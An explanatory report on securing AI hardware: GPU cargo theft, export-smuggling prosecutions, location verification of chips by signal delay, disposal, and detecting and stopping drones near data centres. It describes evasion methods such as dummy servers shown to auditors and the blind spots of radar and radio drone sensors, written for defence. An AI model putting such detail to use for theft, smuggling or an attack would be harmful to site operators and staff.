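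Independent auditors certify companies at the stricter TAPA levels, but a company may assess itself at the lowest level. A buyer that asks only for "TAPA certification" could therefore get much less security than it expects. The buyer should specify the level and ask whether TAPA has waived any requirement for the warehouse or fleet it plans to use.

A certificate also covers only the company that holds it. Freight companies often pass loads to subcontractors, so the contract should forbid subcontracting without the owner's written consent. For accelerators, it makes sense to require level A warehouses and level 1 lorries, and to ban unattended stops.

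Insurance needs separate attention because an airline's default liability for lost cargo is far below the value of the hardware. The Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air transport, limits that liability to roughly $35 a kilogram unless the sender declares a higher value and pays any extra charge. A compute tray is worth more than $8,000 a kilogram.

### What thieves have taken

Press estimates of recent thefts vary widely. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) cites experts who put the loss of AI data-centre components between June and late October 2026 at more than $100 million. Rogelberg gives $150 million for AI hardware theft, and Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* puts the total in the hundreds of millions. The estimates probably count many of the same thefts, so adding them together would overstate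 the losses. They are small compared with Nvidia's data-centre sales. Theft in transit is a minor cost for the industry as a whole, although one stolen load could ruin a small cloud company.

In the best-documented recent case, a shipment of Nvidia hardware reportedly worth $11.4 million disappeared on its way from California to Texas. According to Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California*, the shipment was six pallets of GPUs, collected by a truck posing as a food carrier's. Brink (2026) is more cautious in *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas*. Oakland police confirmed to him that they were investigating a grand theft, but the carrier's identity and the circumstances were still unclear in November.

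At that value, each pallet was worth $1.9 million, about the price of 60 H200 cards. If the account of the false food carrier is right, somebody handed the thieves the goods, so a stronger warehouse door would not have helped. Dock staff should have the driver's name, the vehicle's registration and a one-time collection code in advance. Before loading, they should also call the haulier on a telephone number from the original contract, since thieves have also broken into accounts to get at shipments.

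Some thieves use force. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) describes attacks on shipments between Silicon Valley and Southern California, based on the account of Gerardo Pachuca, a freight security consultant and former detective. The thieves rammed the security escorts on some of the shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*. Because a minor collision may be staged, drivers should know before leaving how to respond to one. Usually they should keep the doors locked and call the control room and the police before getting out.

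Thieves also take cargo other than chips. Hale (2026), in *Organized criminals are increasingly targeting data center cargo*, reports thefts of copper wire and construction materials in hauls worth $1.3 million. Copper can be easier to sell than a GPU because it has no serial number and any scrap dealer may buy it. Losing it could delay the opening of a hall full of far more expensive hardware.

#### Trackers, escorts and load size

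A tracker limits a loss only if someone notices a problem and can respond. A lorry travelling at 90 km/h can move more than 22 km between reports if its tracker reports every 15 minutes, but only 1.5 km if it reports every minute. Thieves have interfered with satellite positioning signals, so a second tracker inside the crate should work out its position in a different way, such as from mobile-phone masts. The control room should treat silence from the trackers or a mismatch between their positions as an alarm.

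Suppose a lorry carries ten GB300 racks worth $50 million. If we assume a 1 in 1,000 chance that the load is stolen on each trip, the expected loss is $50,000 a trip. If we also assume that an escort costs $10,000 and prevents half of such thefts, it saves $25,000 a trip on average and is worth hiring. For a lorry with two racks, the escort saves only $5,000, which is less than it costs.

Splitting 100 racks among 50 lorries instead of ten leaves the total expected loss at $500,000. But it reduces the worst single theft from $50 million to $10 million, which may matter more to a company that could not survive the larger loss.

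### Diversion by a buyer or middleman

Guards, locks and escorts do little against diversion, because the warehouse staff are filling a valid order when they load the lorry. Useful checks cover who the buyer is, where the chips are going and whether they are still there months later. US prosecutions show how these checks have worked in practice.

#### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025, the US government announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into the smuggling of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs. Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of the chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified shipping papers to conceal what the goods were and who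 would receive them. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China.

The news site The Wire China reconstructed the purchases from court documents. Hsu first bought 60 circuit boards from Lenovo for $10.8 million, each designed to connect up to eight GPUs. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the boards travelled through New York and Singapore to Hong Kong. For his next order, worth $55.6 million, he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. Lenovo's end-user checks failed both times. Prosecutors have not accused Lenovo of taking part, and the company says Hsu falsified his identity, paperwork and assurances.

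Government checks worked better. In February 2025, agents of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, stopped part of the second order in Atlanta. In May, the agency received a tip about pallets of GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent visited two days later, and BIS soon removed the goods.

The smugglers apparently thought that thieves had taken the chips, and someone connected with the buyer offered $1 million to get them back. Before paying, the buyer's side sent a team to open the boxes and compare the contents with photographs, which was a more careful check than anyone had made of Hsu's customers.

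Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors allege that Gong had workers cover Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and that the export papers described the GPUs as ordinary computer parts. They accuse Yuan of organising the inspectors and discussing false explanations to get detained goods released.

#### An order that the suppliers stopped

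In March 2026, prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to send AI servers to China through Thailand. The charges are still allegations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023 on behalf of a Thai company. Six hundred of them contained export-controlled chips. He signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China and later paid more than $20 million towards the order.

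A person reading an email stopped the scheme after the certificate had failed to. English asked the server maker to add Zheng and Kelly to a discussion of the compliance review. The maker replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" that the recipients included nobody from the Thai buyer. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the Thai user. The sale fell through, as did a second attempt to order 500 servers through another Thai company.

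CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identifies the server maker as Supermicro and says the chipmaker is probably Nvidia. The Daily Signal reports that, according to the criminal complaint, both companies alerted the authorities.

#### Dummy servers in a warehouse

A much larger case also centres on Supermicro, although the company is not a defendant. In March 2026, prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, its Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. A logistics company repacked many of them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say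 servers worth at least $510 million went there over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

The indictment alleges that the defendants deceived inspectors by filling the buyer's storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of machines that had already gone to China. They allegedly presented the dummies during an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. Later, Sun and another broker allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

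The dummies were available for a second use, which suggests that the company's audit had not exposed them. The manufacturer's internal approval process also failed, allegedly because a board member and a senior manager were among the people deceiving it. In the Zheng case, the alleged fraudsters were outside both suppliers, and a second company reviewed the order. A seller should therefore have someone who does not answer to the sales managers decide on large exports, and let the chipmaker contact the user independently.

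AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including obstruction of justice. Liaw denies the charges and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. On 8 December, prosecutors added a Chinese citizen, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case. They accuse him of placing orders through his own companies for the Singapore company Megaspeed and customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that he is also at large. Sun's plea does not prove the charges against the other three.

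In October, authorities also arrested the owner of a California technology company on suspicion of helping to smuggle more than $300 million in servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Some transfers may be legal. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States later leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

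#### Inspecting more than the label

An inspector can check for dummy servers by switching one on and having its GPUs prove their identity by attestation, using their built-in keys. This is a better test than counting boxes and reading labels, which would not detect a good dummy. The inspector must choose which servers to test, because a host who chooses them can offer the few that work.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers, which is too many to test in full. If all of them were dummies, one test would be enough. If one in ten were a dummy, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, but if only one in a hundred were, the inspector would need to test about 280 for the same chance. Sampling is good at detecting wholesale diversion but can easily miss the loss of a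 few machines. Inspectors who visit several warehouses should also compare the device identities from each, to prevent the same working server from being presented twice.

### Verifying location by signal delay

An inspection shows where a chip was on one day, whereas location verification would let the chip's maker or a regulator check its location repeatedly from a distance. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

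No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Here d is the distance from the landmark to the chip, t is the round-trip time and c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. Dividing by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways.

Suppose a company says its GPUs are in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from a landmark server in Singapore, and one GPU replies to that server in 8 milliseconds. Light travels 300 km per millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the GPU is at most 300 × 8 / 2, or 1,200 km, from Singapore. Hainan, the Chinese island province, is more than 1,900 km away, so the GPU cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. If someone had moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, a reply would take more than 17 milliseconds even over a perfect connection, and at least 26 over optical fibre, where light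 travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less. If the GPU in Kuala Lumpur answered in 30 milliseconds because of a busy network, the limit would be 4,500 km. A circle of that radius includes both Kuala Lumpur and much of China, so the result would be inconclusive. Delays can only add to the travel time, so the landmark should send many requests and use the fastest reply. Several landmarks in different directions narrow the area further, because the chip must lie within the limit for each one.

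The landmark needs to be fairly close. Every extra millisecond, including time the chip spends calculating its signature, adds 150 km to the limit. A verifier could subtract a fixed allowance for the calculation, but a chip that was faster than expected could then appear closer than it is. Subtracting nothing is safer, although it makes the circle larger.

The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone extracted the key, another machine near the landmark could answer in the chip's place, and the delay would reveal only where that machine was. Secure key storage in the hardware therefore matters as much as accurate timing. The landmarks also need protection, because an incorrect clock or landmark position would make the result wrong.

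A GPU cannot respond to a location check if it is in a box, has no power or runs on an isolated network. Some of the most secure data centres, such as those with the Red Zones of the SL5 draft standard, limit outside connections on purpose. A missing response is therefore a reason to send an inspector, but not evidence of smuggling. Location checks also do not reveal who is using a chip. A customer in a restricted country could rent it over the internet while every check showed it at its documented location.

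### Whether location checks should be compulsory

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some means of tracking the location of advanced AI chips. As drafted, it allowed facility inspections, company statements, or signals that make the GPU report its location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These options differ greatly in strength. Hsu and English both gave written or spoken assurances about the end user, so a rule that accepted company statements alone would add little.

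On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the bill and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). By 8 December the House's version contained all three, and Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the momentum to criticism of Nvidia's chief executive from both parties, including over whether the company's leaders had complied with export law. The requirement was not yet law, and the final text could still change which kinds of check would satisfy it.

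Nvidia already has monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which can help customers see where their GPUs are. An honest owner could use it to find missing hardware, but it is optional, so a buyer who planned to divert chips would not install it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could implement the tracking. They never put this in writing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. Foster is not neutral, since he wants the bill to pass, but the physics and existing software make his account plausible.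 "Untested" is a fairer criticism than "infeasible", because a method can work in a trial and still produce many false alarms across millions of chips.

Opponents can also argue that a compulsory reporting channel gives hackers another target, and that foreign customers may distrust hardware that reports to an American company. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible tracking functions in its H20 chip. Both problems would be smaller if the chip only signed a random number, without revealing its workload or accepting shutdown commands, and the owner could send the signed replies through their own gateway. The gateway would add some delay, but this would be tolerable if the landmark were nearby.

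The main evidence for compulsory checks comes from the prosecutions. Sellers relied on buyers' statements, an audit apparently accepted dummies, and a tip from an unknown person uncovered part of the Gatekeeper network. BIS has also lost experienced staff since the start of 2025, as The Wire China reports, so it can visit only some of the places where chips are supposed to be. A daily signal check might have shown within days that servers sold to Southeast Asia were missing or elsewhere. Even if the smugglers had kept them offline, the buyer would have had to explain why hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of new servers were never switched on.

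Signal checks seem worth requiring for large networked sites, once a trial has measured their false alarm rate. Isolated sites and stored chips would still need physical inspections. Even with both measures, a determined state could acquire some chips, but moving thousands of them would be harder. Rewards for informants, which another bill before Congress would introduce, might be cheaper than either measure.

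### Spares, returns, resale and destruction

The example site of 740 racks would need about 267 spare compute trays, worth around $64 million, to follow Lenovo's advice of keeping 2% in stock. Staff should store the trays in numbered, sealed boxes, and two people should count them, including one who does not run the storeroom. They should also open a few boxes at random and test the trays, since an intact seal does not prove what was in the box when it was sealed.

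Repairs can put almost as much hardware outside the fence. The site has about 18 repair visits a day. If a third of them end with a tray going back to the supplier for four weeks, about 170 trays, worth about $40 million once repaired, are off site at any time. These small parcels can easily receive less attention than the original delivery, so the operator should use the same collection checks for both and investigate any tray that is late.

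A supplier often sends back a different tray from the one it received, so the operator has to record both serial numbers and the supplier has to confirm what happened to the old tray. Otherwise a tray listed as "returned" in the operator's inventory could disappear without either company noticing. A replacement should start on a separate test network, where staff reinstall its firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) and verify its identity before it enters the hall.

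The supplier's repair desk can help find diverted hardware, because a request for service reveals a serial number and usually an address. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* quotes Nvidia as saying that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. Refusing support lowers the hardware's value to a smuggler, though independent repairers can replace some of that support.

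Storage drives should stay on site when a tray leaves. If a drive has always encrypted its contents, erasing the key makes the data unreadable in seconds, provided no copy of the key survives. Staff should shred drives that held the most sensitive models. They should also shred failed drives, because they may be unable to confirm that erasure worked. The GPU's main memory loses its contents without power, but a tray also has small permanent memory chips that can hold settings or keys, and the owner needs the manufacturer's procedure for clearing them.

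Retired accelerators are still valuable. An operator that scrapped 1,000 H100 cards could give up at least $27 million at the prices sellers quote for them. Resale is usually the better choice, but it creates a new risk of diversion by a buyer the manufacturer may never have dealt with. The seller should verify the final user independently, check whether the sale needs an export licence, and give the manufacturer the new owner's name for each serial number. The US export rule has its own conditions for shipping and disposing of chips. A sale contract can require the buyer to report any further sale, but the original owner will have little ability to enforce this after the chips have been sold twice.

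Destruction makes sense for chips that nobody can lawfully buy, or whose secrets the owner cannot reliably erase. The chips are most vulnerable to theft on the way to the recycler, because a working card is worth far more than its metal and a certificate of destruction is easy to falsify. For a large batch, the operator can bring a mobile shredder to the site. Two employees should scan each serial number immediately before the item enters the shredder, film the process, and weigh the material before and after. If 36 compute trays weigh 1,044 kg and the shredded material weighs 1,015 kg, the missing 29 kg equals the weight of one tray.

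## Detecting drones early enough to act

Fence sensors and door contacts detect people on the ground, so a site needs separate equipment to detect drones, and a plan for using it. Most of the alarms will probably be for harmless flights. In 2021, INTERPOL and the Norwegian police tested drone detectors at Oslo airport (INTERPOL, 2022). Before the test, the police recorded 32 unauthorised drones making 125 illegal flights inside the 5 km no-fly zone. INTERPOL says that most such intrusions are unintentional, but that intent is very hard to judge during the incident.

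### Reported sightings

Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (August 2026), a briefing for data-centre operators, found very few publicly reported drone incidents at data centres compared with the disruption at airports, but members of Uptime's network had raised concerns. Uptime expects attackers to use drones for surveillance, hacking and direct attacks. The count may be low partly because a site without sensors can easily miss a small drone at night, and a company that notices one has little reason to publicise it.

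Most publicly known attacks have happened in wars. Besides the Gulf strikes, drones reportedly damaged three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Drone Strikes Hit Three Yandex Data Centers, Disrupting Digital Services*).

Observing a site from the air is much easier than attacking it. *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* (Simon, 2026) used footage from a drone's thermal camera to show that at least 45 of 62 gas generators were running at DataOne, an AI data centre in Vineland, New Jersey. The footage was gathered for journalism and did the site no physical harm, but a saboteur could use similar footage to learn which machines a site depends on.

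American nuclear operators filed 67 reports of drones over or near their facilities between February 2024 and March 2026 (Moltzen, 2026, *NRC Records*). Five drones came within about 30 m of the reactor at River Bend Station in Louisiana.

Many of these reports are based on what someone saw in the dark. According to a log published by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, a contractor at Three Mile Island reported a drone at 6:54 p.m. on 9 February 2026. It stayed for four or five minutes, and the guards who responded did not see it. State police heard about it almost two hours later and saw nothing either. At the Byron plant in Illinois, by contrast, drone activity continued for more than two hours. The size and distance of a light are hard to judge at night, so some of the reported drones may have been larger aircraft further away.

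### Four kinds of drone

The sizes and speeds below are rough, and some models fall outside them.

| Drone | Typical size | Typical speed | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless hobbyist's | 0.25–1.5 kg, 20–40 cm across | 10–20 m/s | A crash, or wasted guard time |
| Used to observe or intrude on wireless networks | 1–10 kg, up to 1 m across | 10–25 m/s | Knowledge of the site, or access to a network |
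| Small armed drone | 1–15 kg, up to 1 m across | 15–40 m/s | People and outdoor equipment |
| Long-range one-way attack drone | About 200 kg, with a wingspan of 2.5 m | About 50 m/s; jet models are faster | The building and its power and cooling |

Hobbyists and spies can fly the same model of drone, so guards have to judge a drone partly by its behaviour. *Suspicious Unmanned Aircraft System Activity Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* (2025), from CISA, the US agency for infrastructure security, lists warning signs such as flying along the perimeter, moving between sensitive assets, and appearing repeatedly during deliveries of sensitive material. Masked lights and dangling wires are also suspicious.

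CISA also warns that a drone can carry a small computer made to exploit wireless networks. A drone hovering near wirelessly controlled cooling equipment could therefore threaten an AI site, even if it has no visible camera or weapon.

The threat from small armed drones outside war zones is harder to assess. Flashpoint's *Data Center Physical Security* (2026) argues that public anger at AI and cheap drones that can carry a payload have together created a new danger for data centres. Flashpoint sells threat intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in such warnings. Uptime's finding gives little reason to think such attacks are common.

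### How the sensors work, and what they miss

**Radar** sends out radio waves and measures their echoes. The delay gives the target's distance, and the change in frequency gives its speed towards or away from the radar. Spinning propellers add small frequency changes, which help software distinguish drones from birds. Radar works in the dark and needs no signal from the drone.

Radar still mistakes some birds for drones, according to *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025). Echoes and interference also make detection harder in built-up areas, according to the survey *Securing the Skies* (2025). Drones that hover or move only vertically are difficult for radar to detect, according to *Unmanned Aircraft System Detection* (2019), technical advice from the FAA, the American aviation regulator. The FAA also lists moisture and wind among the things that impair sensors,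 so *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (2025) goes too far in describing radar as unaffected by weather.

**Radio-frequency receivers** listen for the link between a drone and its pilot. Many compare the signal with a library of signals from known drone models. Several receivers together can also locate a transmitter by comparing the signal's direction or arrival time, which can reveal the pilot as well as the drone. Radio waves travel 300 m in a microsecond, so receivers that compare arrival times need very accurate clocks.

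The library of drone signals needs constant updating. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure from Drones*, Hale (2026) describes a team at Rowan University that works with the detection company AeroDefense and flies different drones every week to record their signals. Hale reports no detection rates. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) reports that researchers have recognised drones from radio signals with 97.8% and 99.1% accuracy. Those results do not show how often a receiver would find an unfamiliar drone above a noisy industrial site.

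A drone that navigates by itself may send no radio signal, leaving a radio receiver with nothing to detect. Long-range one-way attack drones can follow a route programmed before launch, so a site that expects them needs radar or another sensor that does not depend on the drone's transmissions. *Distributed Multisensor ISAC* (2025) recommends combining radar, which can detect silent drones, with receivers, which can reveal more about drones that transmit.

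**Cameras** are better at checking a target than finding one. A camera zoomed in to a 2-degree field of view covers only 1/180 of the horizon. If its image is 1,920 pixels wide, a drone 30 cm across spans about 16 pixels at 1 km and five or six at 3 km, too few to recognise it reliably. A one-way attack drone with a 2.5 m wingspan, flying towards the camera, spans about 46 pixels at 3 km. Fog and buildings can hide either drone. Thermal cameras help at night but can follow a bird or an airliner by mistake.

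**Microphones** pick up the regular tones of propellers, which birds do not make. *DroneShield-AI* cites a range of up to 80 m in one study and false-alarm rates of 8% to 15% in realistic settings. A drone flying at 20 m/s covers 80 m in four seconds. Fan noise at a large data centre would probably reduce this range, so microphones there are more useful for confirming a target than for giving warning.

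The law requires many drones to broadcast their identity and position by radio, a signal called **Remote ID**. In the United States, the signal also gives the position of the pilot or the take-off point. A receiver is a cheap way to identify a careless but law-abiding pilot. CISA treats a missing broadcast as a possible sign of tampering, but some lawful drones are exempt, including many hobby drones under 250 grams.

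Data centres are also difficult places to use drone-detection sensors. The FAA warns that nearby air-conditioning units and electric motors can interfere with a sensor's ability to determine direction, and that large objects reflect radio signals. An AI campus has many such machines and large objects. Its owner should test the sensors with the cooling plant at full load, and again after each new hall is built.

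### Radar range and the size of the target

A radar pulse spreads out as it travels, so the power that reaches a target falls with the square of the distance. The echo spreads out in the same way on its return. The power that gets back to the radar therefore falls with the fourth power of the distance:

P = k × σ / R^4

Here P is the power of the echo at the radar, R is the distance and k depends on the radar itself. The target's radar cross-section, σ, measures in square metres how strongly it reflects. The radar needs some minimum echo power, so its greatest range varies with the fourth root of the cross-section:

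R_max ∝ σ^(1/4)

A radar's detection range is proportional to the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, so a target with one-sixteenth the cross-section is detected at half the range. For example, a radar that detects a target with a cross-section of 0.16 square metres at 6 km would detect a small drone with a cross-section of 0.01 square metres at 3 km. A range in a brochure is therefore of little use unless the brochure also gives the target's cross-section. Doubling the range for the same target takes 16 times the transmitted power, if nothing else about the radar changes.

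The formula also assumes a clear line of sight. If a radar stands on a 10 m mast, 200 m from a hall 20 m high, the hall hides everything in that direction below 160 m at a distance of 3 km. Moving the radar to the hall's roof would improve detection more than buying a more powerful one, and would cost much less.

### Working out the warning time

Warning time is the detection range divided by the drone's speed. The table assumes that a drone flies straight at the hall from 3 km away, that an operator needs 20 seconds to identify it, and that deciding to raise the alarm and announcing it takes another 15 seconds.

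| Step | Drone at 20 m/s | Drone at 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time from 3 km | 150 s | 60 s |
| Identification | −20 s | −20 s |
| Decision and announcement | −15 s | −15 s |
| Time left to act | 115 s | 25 s |

The slower drone may leave less time than shown in the table. If it is only 30 cm across and the camera operator cannot recognise it until it is 1 km away, 100 seconds have already passed. After the 15 seconds for the decision, 35 seconds remain. A large one-way attack drone is faster but easier to recognise at a distance.

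The larger drone should also be easier to detect. If its radar cross-section is ten times that of the small drone, the same radar can detect it 1.78 times as far away, at about 5.3 km, because detection range scales with the fourth root of cross-section. At 50 metres per second, the drone would take 107 seconds to arrive, leaving 72 seconds after the operator has identified it and decided how to respond. Its actual cross-section depends on its design and the angle of view, so the operator should not count on the extra time.

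Moving sensors outwards also gains time. Six radars spaced evenly on a circle of 5 km radius, each with a range of 3 km, would detect a drone between 6 and 8 km from the centre, depending on its direction. A drone at 50 metres per second would then take 120 to 160 seconds to arrive, at least twice as long as with one radar at the hall. But the operator would need five more radars, land or roofs to put them on, and a licence for each site. Sharing data with the armed forces or neighbouring facilities may be more practical.

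Where attack is likely, the operator can authorise an automatic alarm for any fast target heading for the hall. This saves up to 35 seconds, but staff will sometimes take shelter because of a bird or an aircraft.

### Combining sensors

Suppose a radar detects 90% of drones and a radio receiver detects 80% of those that transmit, and that their failures are independent. If the system sounds an alarm when either sensor detects something, it catches 98% of transmitting drones. If it requires both, it catches only 72%, though with far fewer false alarms. Of drones that don't transmit, the first rule still catches 90% and the second catches none.

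A better arrangement lets the radar raise an alert by itself and uses the other sensors to decide how urgent it is. The radar points a camera at the target, while receivers look for a transmitter and a Remote ID broadcast. If the radar produces 600 false alerts a day and the camera check dismisses 95% of them, 30 still need a guard's attention. The check must not dismiss a target just because fog hides it from the camera.

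Software can combine sensor data at different stages. It can merge the raw data, which keeps the most detail but also the noise, or extract features from each sensor's data first and merge those. It can also analyse each sensor's data separately and combine the conclusions. An operator should be able to see which sensor raised the alarm, because a radar track with no radio signal may need a different response from a hobby drone with a valid broadcast.

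No arrangement of sensors can establish the pilot's purpose. The FAA says that detection systems cannot determine intent or the level of threat.

### What independent tests have found

The Oslo exercise is one of the few independent trials with detailed public results. INTERPOL and the Norwegian police tested 17 systems over three days in September 2021 while the airport kept operating. The suppliers had nine hours to install their equipment and used their own trained operators. The drones were ordinary commercial models that nobody had modified to make them harder to detect.

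The test of radio-based systems took place in cloudy weather with three drones, the smallest weighing 249 grams. It rained during the radar test, so the police flew only a 3.84 kg drone. The table gives the time from the start of each test to the first detection. The medians come from the individual results and leave out one set of combined-system results that appears to be a copy of the radar figures.

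| Type of system | Range of times | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-based | 0–109 s | 34 s |
| Radar | 17–106 s | 65 s |
| Combined sensors | 9–273 s, with one flight missed | 45 s |

An operator cannot simply subtract these figures from the warning times above, because they are not measured from the moment a drone came within range. They still show why a quoted range is not enough, since a drone at 50 metres per second travels more than 3 km in 65 seconds.

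Three of the radars produced 25 false alarms in about 57 minutes of testing, or more than 600 a day at that rate. This count leaves out the fourth radar because its false-alarm figures are identical to another's. A quiet rural site in dry weather might have far fewer false alarms than a busy airport in the rain. Only four of the seven radio-based systems showed a position for the pilot, and one of the four got it wrong on one flight.

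INTERPOL's average overall scores are a poor basis for choosing equipment. The averages were 253 for radio-based systems, 249 for systems that combine sensors and 223 for radar, so combining sensors appears to have brought no benefit. But systems earned points for details such as the drone's manufacturer, which radar cannot identify, and the scores leave out the flight that a combined system missed. The radar average also divides the total by 15 tests, although the detailed results cover only 11. Dividing by 11 gives 304, the highest of the three averages.

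American trials have been larger, but less has been published about them. *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process* (Lyons and Patterson, 2024) describes 14,772 flights by 42 drones at five airports. Of 21 detection technologies, 62% completed the programme, but the presentation gives no detection rates or ranges.

In April 2025, the FAA moved its testing beyond airports with a two-week trial at Cape May, New Jersey. The FAA says the equipment detected and identified all of the more than 100 commercial and home-built drones used, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Regulation and Technology Changes Needed for Drone Detection, Mitigation in US Airspace*. The home-built drones made this a harder test than Oslo in one respect. But without the distances, false alarms and results for each sensor, a buyer cannot tell how much warning the equipment would give. The Transportation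 Security Administration led further trials at a Florida air base in July 2026, according to the FAA's *TSA cUAS Testing Support* (2026).

Before buying a detection system, an operator should commission its own test on site. The site's guards should operate the system, and the test should include a small drone, a silent one, a hovering one and a night flight. Someone independent of the supplier should record every missed drone and false alarm.

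### Acting on a warning without stopping the drone

Most private operators cannot lawfully jam or shoot down a drone, but they can still respond to a warning. *Drones and datacenters*, an industry article from Data Centre Solutions, calls some of these responses "soft mitigation". They cost little compared with the sensors, but the site has to plan and practise them.

When an attack is possible, the first step is to move people under cover. In the 25 seconds left in the fast-drone example, someone hurrying at 2 metres per second can cover 50 m. Technicians in a large cooling yard would therefore need a shelter within 50 m, away from fuel and glass. If the nearest door were 200 m away, reaching it would take 100 seconds. If a drone seems only to be watching, guards can keep trays inside the loading dock and hold back deliveries until it leaves. If it hovers near wireless equipment, network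 staff should look for unfamiliar devices and connections.

Guards should call the police while the drone is still there. At Three Mile Island, responders might have found the drone within two or three minutes, but state police were called far too late. The site should agree beforehand whom to call and what to report, including the drone's position, direction and appearance.

The pilot may be easier to catch than the drone. Guards can look for the pilot from the roof or use the pilot's position from a receiver or Remote ID. CISA advises consulting the police before deciding whether to approach. If the pilot will talk, a guard can ask why they are flying and whether they could avoid the site. A pilot who hides, runs away or tries to destroy equipment gives the police more reason to investigate. Communications law may restrict some receivers, so CISA's *Protect Critical Infrastructure and Public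 Gatherings* recommends getting legal advice before using detection equipment.

Knowing the area's normal drone traffic saves effort. CISA suggests asking the FAA's local office about delivery routes and test areas, and talking to model-aircraft clubs. The site also has to tell guards about its own drones, since some operators use them for patrols and temperature checks. Guards should log unexplained flights even if they seem harmless, because several short visits along the same fence may reveal a pattern.

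After an incident, staff should save the radar track, radio recordings, video and radio calls before the system overwrites them. All the clocks should agree. In Oslo, one system showed no time on its screen, so the evaluators had to match events to its log by hand. Witnesses should each write down what they saw before discussing it. If the drone has landed or crashed, staff should keep people away and leave it for the police, since it may carry something dangerous and its memory may help identify the pilot.

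## Stopping a drone, and how each method fails

Sensors give a site time to act, but stopping a drone requires other equipment and the legal authority to use it, which most private operators lack. No method works on every kind of drone, and some are unusually risky near a data centre, which is full of electronics and depends on accurate clocks.

The ranges in the table are rough and vary with the equipment, the drone and the weather. The prices come from C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026).

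| Method | Works best against | Rough range | Cost per shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio jamming | Drones that a pilot flies by radio | Hundreds of metres to a few kilometres | Electricity |
| False navigation signals | Drones that navigate by satellite | Several kilometres | Electricity |
| Takeover of the control link | Known commercial models | One to several kilometres | Electricity |
| Net | Small, slow drones | Tens of metres from a hand-held launcher | A new net |
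| Interceptor drone | Propeller-driven drones of most sizes | Several kilometres or more | $3,000–$5,000 |
| Gun | Drones of most sizes at close range | 1 km for a machine gun, up to 4 km for a cannon | Ammunition |
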